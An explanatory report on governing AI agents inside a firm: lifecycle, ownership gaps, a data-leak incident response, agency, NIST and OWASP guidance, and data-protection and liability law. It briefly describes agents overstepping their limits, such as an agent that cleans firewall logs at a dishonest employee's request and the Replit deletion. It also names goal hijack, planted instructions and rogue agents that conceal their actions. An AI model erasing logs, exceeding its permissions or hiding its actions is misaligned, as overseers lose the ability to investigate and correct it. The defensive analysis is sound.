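In June a colleague suggests that the agent could also arrange refunds. It would need hotels' bank details and the right to change records, so two rows of its register entry would be wrong and Priya has to review the agent before the change. In the agencies' invented example of what can happen without such a review, a firm checks a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. Priya decides to leave refunds to her staff.

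The following year the courier launches a good tracking page, and Tarn retires the agent. Tarn has to delete the agent's account, cancel its tokens, withdraw the access it had at the courier, stop its scheduled jobs, and have the model's supplier delete any stored conversations. Tarn should keep the logs, because a customer may complain months later. Only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

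### When the owner resigns

Suppose instead that Priya resigns and leaves on 30 September 2026. The personnel department closes her account that evening. The delivery agent keeps working because it has its own identity.

Microsoft calls the person accountable for an agent its "sponsor" and the technician who looks after its settings its "owner". It requires a sponsor for every new agent identity. If nobody names one, the user who creates the agent usually becomes its sponsor. These records go out of date when sponsors leave. If Tarn had 200 agents, each with a sponsor, and 15% of sponsors left every year, about 30 agents a year would need a new one.

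Sources disagree on whether an agent like Priya's passes automatically to a new sponsor when its sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that nobody is told about the transfer unless the firm sets up a workflow to announce it. Simform, a software consultancy that sells help with agents, concludes from Microsoft's operating instructions that the transfer itself also depends on such a workflow, and on the directory listing a manager for the person who left. Tarn could check by closing a test account that sponsors a test agent. In both accounts, the agent keeps its permissions and, without a workflow, no one knows they are now responsible for it.

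On 5 October the courier starts listing every stop on the van's route in its replies, with a contact name, a mobile number and sometimes a delivery entrance code. The agent starts telling hotels which stops come before theirs, and includes those details. An automatic warning about the new data goes to Priya's closed mailbox. She had put off the September review because she was leaving. On 12 November a hotel phones to say that it has another hotel's door code. By then the agent has run for 43 days without an owner.

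A leaver's checklist would have prevented most of this. The personnel department could refuse to close a departing employee's file until each of their agents has a new owner or is switched off. Microsoft provides workflow tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship. Emails are easy to ignore, though, so it would be safer to suspend any agent whose new owner has not accepted the role within two weeks. Suspending an agent might delay answers to some hotels, but their complaints would prompt someone to investigate.

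An agent with a current owner may still have several people managing parts of its access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that responsibility for agents' logins and permissions was split between teams. Tarn's register should therefore name one person who can decide to stop each agent, regardless of who maintains its software.

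### After a leak

The hotel phones at 2 p.m. on a Thursday. Tarn's response should go roughly like this:

1. **Suspend the agent without deleting it.** Deletion could destroy evidence. In Microsoft's system a sponsor can disable an agent but cannot switch it back on, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. A manager with no technical training can therefore stop an agent but can't restart it too early.
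2. **Revoke its tokens.** This includes access to outside services such as the courier, since tokens already issued may go on working.
3. **Preserve the records.** Investigators need the prompts, the tool records and the model version. Microsoft sells tools that search, preserve and export agents' interactions. Speed matters if the firm deletes prompts automatically. With a 30-day limit, Tarn would already have lost the first eight days of the leak.
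4. **Find every recipient.** The agent's sent messages are the obvious place to start. Tool calls, shared folders and other agents that read its replies may also hold copies.
5. **Check its memory.** The delivery agent has none, but in other agents leaked details or planted instructions could survive a restart. Any shared memory needs the same check.
6. **Correct the cause and test the correction.** Here, the connector should remove the other stops before the model sees them. The agent restarts only when it has an owner.

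Suppose the agent sent 900 replies between 5 October and the phone call. Searching them for the names of other hotels would find most of the disclosures but miss a reply that gave only a phone number. The tool records are more reliable, because they show which route list the agent had when it wrote each reply. Investigators can compare the contact details in each list with the reply.

An agent under investigation should not be able to alter its own records. In another of the agencies' examples, a dishonest employee asks an agent to install a security update on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

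An inquiry into an employee differs from one into an agent. If Tarn suspected Owen of taking his customer list, it would have to consider his motive, hear his explanation and follow a fair procedure before punishing him. It might also keep the inquiry secret to stop him destroying evidence. An agent has no right to a hearing, and Tarn can suspend it on a weak suspicion with little harm. Investigators can rerun the agent's task on copies of the systems, which they can't do with Owen. They also have to check every other agent with the same connector or model, whereas Owen's guilt wouldn't be evidence against the other account managers.

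When an inquiry starts, Tarn may not know whether it is investigating a person or an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's. If the log lists an agent's actions under Ruth's name, disciplining her on that evidence would be unfair. It would also be a mistake to blame an agent for doing what Owen told it to do. Suspending his agent could alert him, so investigators who suspect the user should copy the records first, provided that no data is still leaving.

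### Guidance from national agencies, NIST and OWASP

Agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published their guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. The guidance is advisory, with no penalty for ignoring it.

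The agencies' advice on data access is much stricter than what most firms do. They say that organisations should never give agents broad access, particularly to sensitive data, and should use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Ruth's agent reads contracts and prices, so the advice would rule it out if taken literally. The delivery agent would probably have qualified in March, but not after the courier began sending it door codes. The agencies also recommend human approval before high-impact actions, and data loss prevention tuned to agents. Those measures would be less necessary if agents handled only harmless data, so the agencies evidently expect many firms to give agents more sensitive data than they advise. For those firms, the most useful recommendations are specific ones, such as checking an agent's authority at each request instead of once when it starts.

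The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agents too, but has not yet issued a standard for them. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft sets no requirements and consists mostly of questions. One is how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combination. Tarn has the second problem with its margin spreadsheet and customer database.

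The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NIST centre running the project has published a summary of them and is still taking comments. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes even a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use in place of "AI".)

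In the meantime, *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two NIST staff members, offers practical but non-binding advice. It advises firms not to let people share their passwords with agents. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and its credentials should be narrow and short-lived. The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

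NIST's other project could eventually have more force because it builds on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026 the page offered a discussion draft only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, so the overlays do not yet specify what data an agent may open.

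OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced these ten risks:

| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Text from an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use |
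| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked or inherited access takes the agent beyond its job |
| Supply chain weaknesses | Someone tampers with a tool or connector |
| Unexpected code execution | An attacker's words lead the agent to run harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false entry affects later tasks |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message misdirects other agents |
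| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected systems |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or acts on its own account |

The list is voluntary and is meant to name risks rather than set limits on data. It works well as a checklist for reviewing an agent, and many of the risks are illustrated by real incidents, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. But the categories overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as a case of rogue agents, although it could equally be tool misuse. Ordinary oversharing has no category of its own. Tool misuse is probably the closest fit for the delivery agent's mistake, since TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous requests among the causes of such misuse. A firm that used only this list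 might prepare well for attackers but overlook leaks that don't involve an attacker.

### Data protection law

Binding duties come mainly from laws that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Tarn is the "controller" of its customers' contact details because it decides why and how to use them. Britain has a very similar law. A controller must have security appropriate to the risk. The law doesn't prescribe labels, sandboxes or separate identities, so Tarn has to choose its measures and be able to defend them. If the model's supplier handles personal data for Tarn, the two also need a contract that limits what the supplier may do with it.

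The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, alteration and destruction, so both the delivery agent's messages and a mistaken clean-up of customer contacts would count. The contact names and mobile numbers are personal data, although the door code and the Bellwether's discount are not by themselves.

Tarn must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Weekends count, so a firm that learned of the leak on Thursday at 2 p.m. has until about 2 p.m. on Sunday. Tarn can send what it knows and add the rest later. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell those people without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

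The Cloud Security Alliance found that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours or days. The 72-hour notification period starts when somebody notices the incident, so time spent looking for the right logs counts towards it. Fines for failures of security or notification can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak does not automatically prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. Tarn's register could help with that proof if it shows a review in September. An entry naming an owner who left six weeks earlier would help the other side.

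### The EU AI Act

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". The Act's heaviest duties for deployers apply only to high-risk uses. In employment, high-risk uses include choosing between job applicants, allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personality, and monitoring or evaluating people's performance. An agent that ranks job applicants is almost certainly high-risk, while one that answers questions about deliveries is unlikely to be.

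Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, so they could not delete everything after 30 days. Employers must also tell affected workers before using such a system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

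A more general duty took effect on 2 February 2025 to make sure staff who use AI understand it well enough, although the European Commission later proposed softening this duty. So for most of Tarn's agents, the AI Act adds little about data loss, and the GDPR matters much more.

### Trade secrets

Tarn's discounts may be protected as trade secrets. In the United States, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have value because others don't know it. EU law similarly requires reasonable steps. Neither requires perfect security, and one leak does not necessarily end the protection.

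The test concerns what Tarn did before the leak. A competitor's lawyer would ask why forty agents could read every hotel's prices, why the spreadsheet had no label, and whether the model's supplier had promised confidentiality. Tarn could answer well if it had restricted the files, kept a list of approved agents and signed a suitable contract. Dev's unapproved agent would be harder to explain, particularly if Tarn knew about it and did nothing. There seems to be no reported ruling yet on how much access a firm can give an AI agent and still pass the test.

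Responding quickly also helps. Under US law, someone who learns a trade secret by accident can become liable for using it once they know about the mistake, unless they have already changed their position in reliance on it. If Tarn's agent sends the Bellwether's discount to a rival hotel, Tarn should write to the rival the same day to explain the mistake and ask it to delete the message. This protection weakens the longer it takes to find every recipient.

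### Whether the agent's act is the employer's

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The best-known ruling on whether a firm is responsible for its agent's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned bad advice, not leaked data. But Tarn would have to make the same argument to blame the delivery agent.

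California has gone further with a statute that, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not careless or that the AI did not cause the harm. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for ensuring that the agents they use comply with it.

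A firm may find it harder to escape liability for an AI agent than for an employee. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge rather than doing his job. Tarn might use the same defence if Owen took his customer list to a competitor. It would struggle to argue that the delivery agent had a grudge, or that answering questions about deliveries was not the agent's job.

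A planted instruction is a harder case, because a stranger caused the disclosure. Courts would probably focus on whether Tarn had taken adequate precautions. The harm was foreseeable, because researchers and suppliers have widely described such attacks.

Suppliers can sometimes face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in 2024 allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against the company that made the hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. But the contract usually determines how much a customer can recover from its supplier. If Tarn pays its supplier $60,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, Tarn would have to pay at least $340,000 of a $400,000 leak itself, even if the model alone caused the leak.
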